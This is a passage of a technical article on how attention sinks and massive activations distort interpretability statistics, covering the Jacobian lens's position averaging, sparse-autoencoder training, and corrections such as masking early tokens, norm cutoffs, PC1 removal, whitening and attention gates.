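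These improvements don't show that short contexts after BOS are the main cause. The SAEs trained on 256-token texts, so the second position makes up only 0.4% of the data and the first five positions together about 2%. Dooms and Wilhelm also found that activations deep in a text stay similar to the same token's activation on its own. If this is the main cause, common tokens would dominate the training data wherever they occur, and the lookup table would help at every position. Training an SAE without the opening positions would distinguish between the two explanations. If it still learned as many single-token features, masking a few more positions after BOS would help little.

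## The Jacobian lens and its position average

The statistics discussed so far average activations or scores computed from them. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, instead averages how much a small change to an activation at one position would alter the model's later states. This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers use to turn any activation in that layer into a ranked list of words. Because the average is taken over token positions, a few unusual positions could distort the matrix and every word list derived from it.

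### From a Jacobian to a list of words

A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a function's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit change in input j. For the function f(x, y) = (x², xy) at x = 3 and y = 2, the rows are (6, 0) and (2, 3), so raising x by 0.01 raises the two outputs by about 0.06 and 0.02. The Jacobian depends on the input values, so at x = 1 and y = 2 its first entry is 2 instead of 6.

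For the J-lens, the input is the residual-stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the Jacobians over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens:

J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

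A Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever that text happens to do with it. The average is meant to keep only the general part. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the matrix that turns final-layer vectors into a score for each vocabulary word. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this becomes the logit lens, an older method that reads a middle-layer activation as if it were already in the final layer.

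The publicly released *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* includes an example prompt that asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Words for Italy appear in the readouts of layers 18 to 26, although the prompt never names the country, and words for the euro rank first at layer 27.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that language models have a small set of representations that they can report, control and reason with, while most of their processing happens outside it. They compare this set to the global workspace, a proposed hub in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes, but don't claim that the two have the same architecture.

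### Which positions supply the most terms

According to the paper's pseudocode, the estimator first adds up the effects of a source position t on all positions from t onwards, then averages these sums over source positions. *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's companion code, describes the same order in its documentation. In a 128-token text, the first position affects 128 positions and the last affects only itself, so early positions contribute many more terms:

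| Source positions | Share of positions | Share of terms |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| First 4 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| First 16 | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| First 64 | 50% | 74.8% |

Averaging over the later positions instead of summing would give every source position the same weight. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs would change nothing, because the final normalization removes that constant scaling of the matrix.

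The first position accounts for 2/(T + 1) of the terms in a text of T tokens, so its share falls to 0.2% at 1,024 tokens. It matters very little as a target because no other position can affect it.

A position's share of the terms can differ from its share of the result, because the terms vary in size and can cancel. If nothing cancelled, the first position's effects would have to be about 64 times larger than average to match those of all the other positions combined. If the other positions' effects partly cancelled, a smaller ratio would be enough.

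Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted lenses to two models that run the same layers repeatedly, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, and to an ordinary one, Qwen3.6-27B. Near the target layer, Jacobians from different texts were similar, but tens of layers away they pointed in different directions and largely cancelled when averaged. At a distance of 39 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, the averaged lens gave the model's actual next word only 2% of the time, though the concept "Italy" was still readable on the boot prompt. The average at that distance retains only what is consistent between texts, which could include an effect of a nearly constant sink vector.

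### Why theory does not settle the direction

Changing a sink's vector could have an unusually small or large effect. Each block normalizes its input, and the Jacobian of that step is inversely proportional to the vector's length. A nudge of fixed size to a sink of length 1,000 therefore changes the next block's normalized input about 100 times less than the same nudge to an ordinary vector of length 10. But many heads at every later position attend strongly to the sink, so any change that gets through reaches the whole text.

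The balance may also differ between layers. Before the massive activation forms, the first token's vector has an ordinary length, and the block that creates the activation can amplify a small change to that vector. If the block's output grows with the square of its input's overlap with a fixed direction, raising that overlap by 1% increases a 1,000-unit activation by about 20 units, twice the length of an ordinary vector. Later blocks might pass this change on or cancel it.

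### Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobians were sometimes heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest, and that the choice of average could then matter. As safeguards, they considered leaving out the first several positions in each text, or any position with a norm more than a set number of standard deviations above the text's mean. They also considered taking the median of each matrix entry across texts, or dropping any text with an unusually large Jacobian.

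Lenses were scored with two tests. The first measured how well a lens recovers a concept that the model needs but doesn't state. It used six kinds of prompts, including multi-step questions, rhyming poems and text with typos. The second removed the lens's direction for that concept from the activations and measured how much the model's output changed.

Five versions of the method, each tested with means and with medians, gave fairly similar results. Taking the mean and stopping at the second-to-last layer recovered concepts slightly better. Holding attention weights fixed when computing the Jacobians sometimes increased the effect on the output. Leaving out the first several tokens didn't meaningfully improve the results, nor did leaving out positions where the next token was punctuation or another symbol.

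This is good evidence that the J-lens's performance on Sonnet 4.5 doesn't depend on masking early positions. It is weaker evidence that sinks leave the matrix unchanged, since two different matrices can perform equally well.

The medians are a weak test for sinks because the researchers average over the positions within each text before taking the median across texts. The median limits the effect of unusual texts, but if every text has a sink at its first position, all 1,000 averages that go into the median include it.

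The norm filter could also miss a smaller sink. In the earlier example, a single sink of norm 1,000 among 127 vectors of norm 10 is about 11 standard deviations above the mean, so any reasonable cutoff removes it. But that sink also inflates the standard deviation. If the same text contains a second sink of norm 300, the second sink is only about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a cutoff of four standard deviations would leave it in.

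Outside researchers can't check how large Sonnet 4.5's massive activations are, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. If these activations are small, as in some open models, masking would have removed little.

### What users of the released code skip

The pseudocode in Anthropic's paper averages over all positions, and the overview in the code's documentation doesn't mention leaving any out. But people who fitted lenses with the code report a setting called skip_first, which excludes the opening positions of each text. Wang and Reid skipped the first 16 positions, and they say they used Anthropic's fitting code unmodified and describe their procedure as the original study's recipe. The Qwen3-8B lens also skips 16, so this is probably the code's default. An engineering write-up on GPT-2 Medium gives attention sinks as the reason for skipping early positions.

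Other users skip a different number of positions. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models, from Qwen3.5-4B to a DeepSeek model with about 280 billion parameters, and skips only four positions. It fits each lens on 25 texts and calls this recipe faithful to the paper. Researchers who fitted a lens to Qwen3.6-27B with the same settings said they skipped the first four tokens because those tokens had anomalously high norms.

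Skipping the first 16 positions of a 128-token text removes 23% of the terms, while skipping the first four removes 6%. Either choice removes a sink at the first position, but not one at a later full stop or line break. Lenses described as following the same recipe can therefore average over noticeably different sets of positions.

Masking the source positions also doesn't remove the sink from the model. A small perturbation at a later position can still change how much that position attends to the sink, and the Jacobian includes this effect unless the researcher holds attention weights fixed. Including the effect is usually desirable, since it is part of how the model responds.

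### A test on GPT-2

Apart from Anthropic's test on Sonnet 4.5, the only published comparison of lenses with and without early positions appears to be a small study of GPT-2 by a self-described beginner. The study took the word that the model itself rated most likely to come next and looked up its rank in each lens's word list, counting from 0 for the top word. It used 60 prompts that had no part in fitting the lens. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the average of the layers' median ranks changed as follows:

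| Positions skipped | J-lens rank, early layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

Early positions therefore made this readout much worse, which is the clearest measurement so far of the direction of their effect on the lens. Sinks probably explain only part of this effect. GPT-2's massive activations are mainly at the first position, which is already excluded when the first 16 positions are skipped, but skipping the next 16 improved the rank by a further factor of 4.7, slightly more than skipping the first 16 did. Positions with little context may have unusual Jacobians for other reasons. Skipping only the first position would show how much of the gain comes from the sink.

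Even with 32 positions skipped, the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens performed worse at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were nearly tied at the other.

The GPT-2 next-token result is less damaging to the J-lens than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Sonnet 4.5, and the J-lens also did worst there, scoring below the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they want the lens to find concepts the model is using, whether or not it is about to output them. On their concept tests, which the GPT-2 study did not include, the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six kinds of prompts.

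It did test one task closer to the lens's purpose, predicting the next five tokens instead of just one. The J-lens was worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats in one layer of GPT-2 small. But words that appear in the text a few tokens later are still not the same as unspoken concepts.

AI wrote the study's code, and the first lenses were fitted on only 30 texts. But refitting on 150 texts barely changed the results, and a check against direct perturbations of the model gave almost exactly the same derivatives. The large change in rank is probably real for GPT-2 small, but there is no good reason to expect the same numbers in larger models or on concept tests.

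The write-up on GPT-2 Medium suggests that masking is not enough in such models. Even with 16 positions skipped, the J-lens predicted the model's output less well than the logit lens. A few directions in the matrix amplified their inputs about ten times more than the direct path through the residual stream. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, J + λI, improved the predictions in every layer. Most of this improvement is unsurprising, because a large λ turns the J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the combination scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens, so the Jacobian may have added something useful.

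### Why the largest entries belonged to outlier dimensions

The beginner's study also kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries and set the rest to zero. The J-lens then appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, its top word was always one of the same nine, and its lists consisted of fillers such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

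This is probably because an entry's size depends on the scale of the coordinates it connects. Suppose one final-layer coordinate typically varies by 100 and another by 1. If a nudge shifts both by 1% of their usual variation, the first changes by 1 and the second by 0.01. The first coordinate's entry is 100 times larger, even though the two shifts are equal relative to each coordinate's usual variation. Keeping the largest entries therefore favours coordinates with large scales.

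The trimmed matrix then maps nearly every activation onto the same few coordinates, so the results look much alike after normalization. Outlier dimensions often affect the scores of frequent words, which would explain the commas. Predicting frequent words also works fairly well on a next-token test, whatever the activation contains.

Rescaling the entries before trimming would be fairer. Multiplying entry (i, j) by the standard deviation of input j and dividing by that of output i gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in input j, measured in standard deviations of output i. The standard deviations should exclude the sinks, which would inflate them. The ordinary J-lens doesn't need rescaling because it keeps all the entries.

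### Giving more weight to large effects

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) kept the position pairs with the largest effects instead of masking them. They define a pair's energy as the squared norm of its Jacobian. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of pairs held most of the energy. These were mainly pairs linking a position to its own output and pairs involving a few special positions.

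They built lenses from different sets of pairs, using the same 200 texts, and averaged the results over Anthropic's six kinds of prompts. The concept score measures how widely the needed concept appears among the lens's top ten words across layers and positions. The next-word score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last one, in which the lens's top word is the actual next word.

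| Pairs used | Concept score | Next-word score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Each position's effect on itself | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Effects on later positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 10–20% raised the concept score by about 18%. The gain was largest on multilingual prompts, but the score on multi-step questions fell slightly. If the largest effects were mostly noise from sinks, this filter should have made the lens worse. The drop at 1% could mean that the most extreme pairs are less informative, or that too few pairs remained.

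Yan and colleagues interpret some of the special positions as carrying important concepts, partly because they appear at the same place in different texts. A sink at the first position would also recur across texts and could affect many later positions. Qwen-Scope found extreme norms in Qwen3-8B most often at the first token, so this explanation is worth testing, but Yan and colleagues report no check for sinks.

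The lens built from each position's effect on itself is the best evidence here about the extra weight on early positions. It gives every source position one term, so the first of 128 positions has 0.8% of the weight, compared with 1.6% in the full lens, and the first 16 have 12.5%, compared with 23.4%. Its concept score was 17.1, against 18.7 for the full lens, so most of the full lens's ability to find concepts in this model doesn't depend on early positions having more terms.

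### Giving equal weight to kinds of tokens

In models that read both images and text, image tokens often far outnumber text tokens, which creates a different imbalance. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) averages the effects separately over image tokens, text tokens and the template tokens that format the prompt, then gives the three averages equal weight. It counts only effects on text positions, since the model produces no output at image positions.

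This stops image tokens from dominating, but it can give a sink more weight. Suppose a 500-token prompt has ten template tokens, and one of them is a sink. A plain average over source positions gives the sink a weight of 1/500. Giving each kind of token equal weight raises that to 1/30, about 17 times higher. Huang and Wang also exclude some other positions, which may prevent the increase in practice.

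They found another problem when reading image activations. The same words ranked near the top for different images, above the name of the object. They attribute this to a large component that all images share, and remove it by subtracting the average activation over a set of reference images before applying the lens. The mean can therefore bias a readout even when the matrix is sound. If the reference average includes a sink, subtracting it would also shift every ordinary activation along the sink's direction, as it does before training an SAE.

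### What the average keeps

Two mathematical analyses ask what an averaged Jacobian measures, and they disagree about whether massive activations undermine the answer. Yan and colleagues relate it to least squares. Let y be the average of the final-layer vectors from a position onwards, treated as a function of the activation h. If activations follow a normal distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

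average Jacobian = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the linear map from h to y that minimizes squared error. The J-lens would then be the best linear predictor of the model's upcoming final-layer states by that measure. Yan and colleagues derive an extra error term for activations that aren't normally distributed.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects that real activations are far from normally distributed, because a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A simple case shows how much the average slope and the least-squares slope can then differ. Suppose one coordinate is about 10 or −10 at 127 positions and 1,000 at a sink. Later layers copy the ordinary values unchanged, but at the sink their output is zero and small changes in the input don't affect it. The average slope is 127/128, or 0.99, which describes ordinary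 positions well. The least-squares slope is only 0.013, because the sink accounts for most of the variance.

The objection is therefore right about the formula, but in this case the failure favours the J-lens. An averaged Jacobian counts a sink as one position among many, however large its activation, while a least-squares fit gives the sink nearly all the weight. This advantage disappears if the sink's own Jacobian is very large.

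Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account. For an input direction v of length one, they write the size of the lens's response as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a is the average size of the effect, ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is over later positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is over contexts. Both ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1. If a nudge has a large effect in every context, but in opposite directions in half of them, ρ_c is zero and the effect disappears from the average. The product doesn't include the activation's variance, so the lens can favour a direction that explains almost none of the variance or nearly all of it.

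The theory was tested on small two-layer transformers trained to track hidden states that generate a sequence. The experiments varied how long each state lasted, how it changed between positions and how consistently the context revealed it. The lens generally ranked the states in the predicted order. The theory suggests that a sink would matter if its effects were both large and consistent. A nearly constant sink vector could make them consistent, but the experiments did not test massive activations.

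Ostrow and colleagues also propose lenses that give later positions weights that rise and fall at a chosen frequency, to pick out information that changes quickly from word to word. This changes the weight given to each distance between source and target but doesn't reduce the weight of a particular source position, so it is not a substitute for masking sinks.

### Which claims researchers have tested against masking

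Only two of these studies compare lenses with and without early positions:

| Lens | Models | Opening positions skipped | Reported effect of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none by default; several in a test | no meaningful improvement |
| GPT-2 study | GPT-2 small | 0, 16 and 32 | much better next-token ranks in early layers |
| Wang and Reid | Ouro-2.6B, Huginn-0125, Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | not reported |
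| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | Qwen3-8B | 16 | not reported |
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | eight open models | 4 | not reported |

The best-supported claim is that the J-lens recovers unspoken concepts in Sonnet 4.5 and that its directions affect the model's output, whether or not the average includes early positions. In open models, the evidence mostly comes from lenses that leave those positions out. For example, Wang and Reid found workspace-like representations in all three of their models with 16 positions skipped. Sinks at the first position could not have directly entered those lenses, but the results don't show how including them would have changed the findings.

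Gurnee and colleagues also report that their qualitative results hold when they count only effects on the present token, keep attention fixed, or use fewer texts. Counting only effects on the present token gives every source position the same number of terms, so it tests the effect of the extra weight on early positions, but not the effect of removing a sink.

Sinks could distort a claim about the workspace's size more than they distort the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues describe the workspace as limited in capacity, and Ostrow and colleagues cite their finding that it never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance. Whether sinks affect that figure depends on how positions are weighted in the average. If squared lengths are pooled over all positions, a sink outside the workspace can make the workspace's share look small. In the 128-token example, even a workspace that held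 all the variation among ordinary tokens would account for only 1.3% of the total. If each position's share counts equally, one sink in that example can change the average by at most 0.8 percentage points.

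## Which correction works on which model

Dropping the first position from a statistic removes nearly all of the distortion in GPT-2 and almost none in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan tested this in six models by measuring the share of variance explained by the first principal component. They ran 128 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens through each model and computed this share from all positions, then without the first position, and finally without any of the tokenizer's special tokens, such as BOS. They also ran Llama and Gemma without BOS, which normally starts those models' inputs.

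| Model | All positions | First position dropped | Special tokens dropped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

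Allowing passages of up to 512 tokens changed these figures by less than three percentage points, except in Gemma with BOS.

Delisle and Tan say only that dropping the first position works where the massive activations are mainly there. Another of their experiments supports this. They replaced the PC1 component of every activation in the running model, either with its average over all positions or with a separate average for each position. If the sink is always at the first position and nearly constant, the second replacement should do no harm. The prediction loss rose by these amounts, in nats:

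| Model | One average for all positions | One average per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.01 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.87 | 1.86 |

Sink positions in the Pythia and Qwen models therefore vary from text to text. Gemma behaves like GPT-2 and Llama here, which is hard to reconcile with the 66.7% in the first table.

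### A padding problem in the Gemma row

Padding is the most likely explanation. Delisle and Tan dropped position zero of the array, which holds a text's first token only if the padding comes at the end. If the padding comes at the front, position zero holds padding in every text shorter than the array, and BOS stays in the statistic.

The token counts support this. Adding BOS increased Gemma's total by 78 tokens instead of 128, so 50 of the 128 passages had already reached the 128-token cap. With padding at the front, dropping position zero would remove BOS from those 50 passages and leave it in the other 78, or 61% of them. The odds for PC1 (its variance divided by the remaining variance) fell from 3.26 to 2.01, or 62% of the original value. With the 512-token cap, no passage filled the array, and dropping position zero left PC1's share of the variance at 70.79%.

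Delisle and Tan say they put padding at the end when collecting SAE training data, but these numbers fit padding at the front. If so, Gemma's sink is at BOS, and correctly dropping that token would have lowered PC1's share to about 15%.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found no massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 2 9B when the input had no BOS token, so statistics averaged over such inputs need little correction. But removing BOS also worsened perplexity in every Gemma model tested, so the cleaner statistics come from a model that predicts text less well.

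### Why one rule fails on another model

In GPT-2, the sink comes from the first position's learned vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the first feed-forward block turns this vector into a massive activation, which later heads match with a learned constant in their queries. Tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut this to 1.7%, while erasing the first token's embedding left it at 56%. Dropping the first position from the average should therefore work in GPT-2 whatever word the text starts with.

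Ran-Milo and colleagues also point out that other architectures lack one or more parts of this mechanism and still form sinks. A correction that works on GPT-2 may therefore fail on other models.

In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens had very large norms, or about one per passage, compared with 2.9%, or about two per passage, in Pythia-1.4B. Dropping the first position halved the odds for PC1 in Pythia-1.4B, as expected if that position held one of two similar sinks and the other came later.

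Wikipedia headings may explain some later sinks. In WikiText, the dataset Delisle and Tan used, section headings are separate entries that start with two or more equals signs. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that repeating the first token gives all the copies identical vectors in Llama and Mistral models. The position encoding in these models changes queries and keys but not values, so attention over the copies averages identical values and returns the same value. The second equals sign in a heading would then have the same massive activation as the first.

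This would explain why the simple mask works on Llama only with BOS, since the equals signs then no longer come first. GPT-2 avoids the problem because it adds a different vector at each position. The numbers for Llama without BOS imply about one later sink for every four passages, a plausible rate for headings. Punctuation is a less likely cause, since *House of Cards* (2024) found no massive activations at full stops in Llama 3 8B. No one seems to have tested the heading explanation. It can't be the main explanation for Pythia-160M, where PC1 also kept 80% of the variance in chunks that mostly started mid-text.

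When researchers join several documents into one long text with BOS between them, dropping the first position removes only one of the sinks. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved BOS to the 16th position in Llama 2 7B, and the share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.01% to 76%, while 92% still had one at the first position. End-of-text markers can have a smaller effect of the same kind. In Delisle and Tan's 2,049-token texts for Pythia-160M, leaving out 22 such markers among 100,000 tokens lowered PC1's share from 33.0% to 31.6%.

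*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. A filter that removes only special tokens or punctuation would miss these.

**Chat templates.** Gemma Scope excluded the tokens that open the user's turn because of their large norms. A filter that uses the tokenizer's list of special tokens would remove the marker that opens the turn, but could miss the role name and line break after it, which are ordinary tokens in many templates.

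A norm cutoff set as a multiple of the median norm is safer than one in absolute units, which doesn't transfer well even between models with the same design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B model whose largest activation was 3,818. Turning off weight decay raised it to 12,275, and doubling the amount of training data lowered it to 1,848.

Masking positions doesn't help when a dimension is an outlier at every position. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a birdsong model in which coordinate 296 of 1,024 lay between 2,550 and 4,625 at all 300,000 tokens, while most other coordinates stayed between −10 and 10. About 80% of the features in an SAE trained on these activations were dead from the start. A cutoff at five times the median norm would remove nothing, because all the vectors are about equally long. Subtracting the mean would help only partly, because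 the coordinate still varies by up to 2,075.

The group solved this by recording activations after the normalization step that precedes the feed-forward block. That step's learned multiplier for coordinate 296 is close to zero, so the model suppresses that coordinate before using the vector.

### The corrections compared

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first token | sinks at the first position | later sinks, outlier dimensions | 1 position in T |
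| Drop the first k positions | early sinks and positions with little context | sinks after position k, outlier dimensions | k positions in T, or 12.5% for 16 of 128 |
| Drop special tokens | sinks at BOS and similar markers, wherever they are | sinks at ordinary tokens, outlier dimensions | no data on special tokens a researcher may want to study |
| Norm cutoff | very long vectors at any token | smaller sinks, outlier dimensions | a choice of cutoff, which may need to differ by layer |
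| Per-token normalization | the extra weight of long vectors | the sink's direction, outlier dimensions | information in vector length |
| Whitening | unequal variance between directions | sink positions as extreme values | more weight on minor directions, often higher total error |
| Remove PC1 | the dominant direction at every position | sink variance in other directions | ordinary information along PC1 |

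GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B with BOS need only the first row. For Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, a norm cutoff or PC1 removal is a better choice. A cutoff is also the natural choice for Falcon 7B and Gemma 3, where sinks can occur at ordinary words. Dropping the first k positions is harder to judge. It can help for reasons unrelated to sinks, as the Jacobian lens results showed, and k = 16 would often miss a sink at the end of the first sentence.

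Removing one principal component is usually enough if the sinks all point in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 before training raised the recurrence of the top 50 SAE features from 4% to 86%. Removing 2 to 50 components gave 74–90%, with no clear gain over removing one. A model like Mistral 7B, whose sinks have several different vectors, might need more than one component removed.

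Removing PC1 can also discard useful information. Delisle and Tan used Llama 3.1 8B's activations to predict the logarithm of each token's position. The predictions explained 95% of the variation with PC1 and 74% without it. For surprisal, which measures how unexpected the next token is, the figure fell from 55% to 19%. This is probably because PC1 identifies BOS, where the model has no context and the next token is hard to predict. Where no sink dominates, removing PC1 has little benefit. For example, it lowered top-50 recurrence in Pythia-1.4B's last layer from 96% to 92%.

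### Whitening against PC1 removal

Delisle and Tan whitened the activations by dividing the part along each principal component by √(λ + ε), where λ is the variance in that direction and ε is one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. Adding ε avoids greatly magnifying directions with almost no variance.

They compared this with PC1 bypass, which trains the SAE without PC1 and then adds it back. Each method used 64 numbers per token, one of which bypass spent on PC1 itself. The table shows the percentage of variance left unexplained:

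| Model | Content: standard | Content: bypass | Content: whitened | Total: standard | Total: bypass | Total: whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Whitening more than doubled total error in Qwen and raised it by 5–13% in the other models. It also slightly increased content error in Gemma.

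In Qwen, the two methods do almost the same thing. Nearly every direction other than PC1 has a variance far below ε, so whitening multiplies these directions by about the same number. Its main effect is to shrink PC1 by a factor of 100 relative to the rest, which lowers PC1's share of the variance from 99.9% to roughly 8%. Training then rewards the SAE less for reconstructing PC1 precisely. About three quarters of the whitened SAE's total error lies along PC1, although that error is only 0.07% of PC1's variance.

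This extra error did not visibly worsen Qwen's predictions. The loss with the SAE inserted was 2.465 nats for both methods, against 2.505 for the standard SAE. Bypass still seems the better default, because it lowered both kinds of error in all four models. But whitening may have other advantages. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening made SAE features better at detecting concepts but made the reconstructions less accurate.

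### Changing the model instead of the statistic

Another approach is to add registers to a vision transformer, which are extra tokens that represent no part of the image. Vision transformers treat each patch of an image as a token, and some of them store large activations at a few background patches. Registers can hold these activations instead.

Delisle and Tan tested registers on DINOv2, an image model. One version had four registers throughout training. For the others, they used a method by Jiang and colleagues that adds a register to a finished model and redirects the neurons responsible for the large activations to it. The scores below cover image patches only:

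| DINOv2 version | PC1's share | Largest norm ÷ median | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Register added, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% |
| Register added, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% |

Registers move the outliers to known positions, so a simple mask can exclude them. Total and content error then nearly agree, which makes the reported score much more informative. But the SAEs' content error rose by about a quarter, and the share of all features that recurred between runs fell from 29% to 14–16%. The rise in error is hard to interpret because the outlier patches also contributed to the content variance in the standard model, and that part may have been easy for the SAE to reconstruct.

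Language models can also train without strong sinks. Su and colleagues list three main designs: gates on attention, changes to softmax, and learned constants that give heads somewhere else to put their attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several gates in their 7B model:

| Gate | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Separate gate per channel, computed from the current activation | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
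| One gate per token, computed from the current activation | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Separate gate per channel, fixed after training | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |

The gate has to respond to the context and act on heads or channels separately. If ordinary norms stayed the same, the drop from 3,818 to 202 would reduce a sink's contribution to the variance by a factor of about 360.

A model can also lose most of the distortion while keeping its sinks, because means and variances depend on the size of activations, not on attention. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* combined learned attention constants with a method that limits weight variance during training. In a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model, the combination reduced the largest activation from 1,416 to 158 and raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 52.0%, although attention stayed concentrated. The constants alone reduced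 massive activations in GPT-2 but not in the Llama-style model.

Peng and colleagues take the opposite approach and make the sink more regular. They reserve some coordinates of the residual stream for the first position and the rest for all other positions. Their models performed about as well as ones with gated attention. This design should make the first position's sink easy to remove from a statistic, though they did not test that.

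Some open models already use such designs. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) give each head a learned constant in the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses gated attention. No one appears to have published results of the position-exclusion test for either, so researchers should still check them for outliers.

### A short checking procedure

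The following checks need only a few hundred texts and no retraining:

1. **Plot the norms.** For each layer, plot the median and largest norm at each position, counting from the first real token and not from the start of a padded array. List the tokens with the largest norms. This shows whether the sinks are at BOS, at later punctuation or at ordinary words.
2. **Plot the coordinates.** Make a histogram of all the activation values and check whether the extreme ones come from a single coordinate. This is how OSU NLP Group found coordinate 296, which a plot of norms by position could easily have missed.
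3. **Compute the statistic twice.** Report it with and without the mask, using the same texts and the same run of the model. If the mask is a norm cutoff, try at least two values.
4. **State the settings.** Give the cutoff as a multiple of the median norm, the share of positions it removes, the layer, the distribution of text lengths, and whether the texts start with BOS. If the cutoff removes far more than one position per text, check that it isn't also discarding ordinary tokens.
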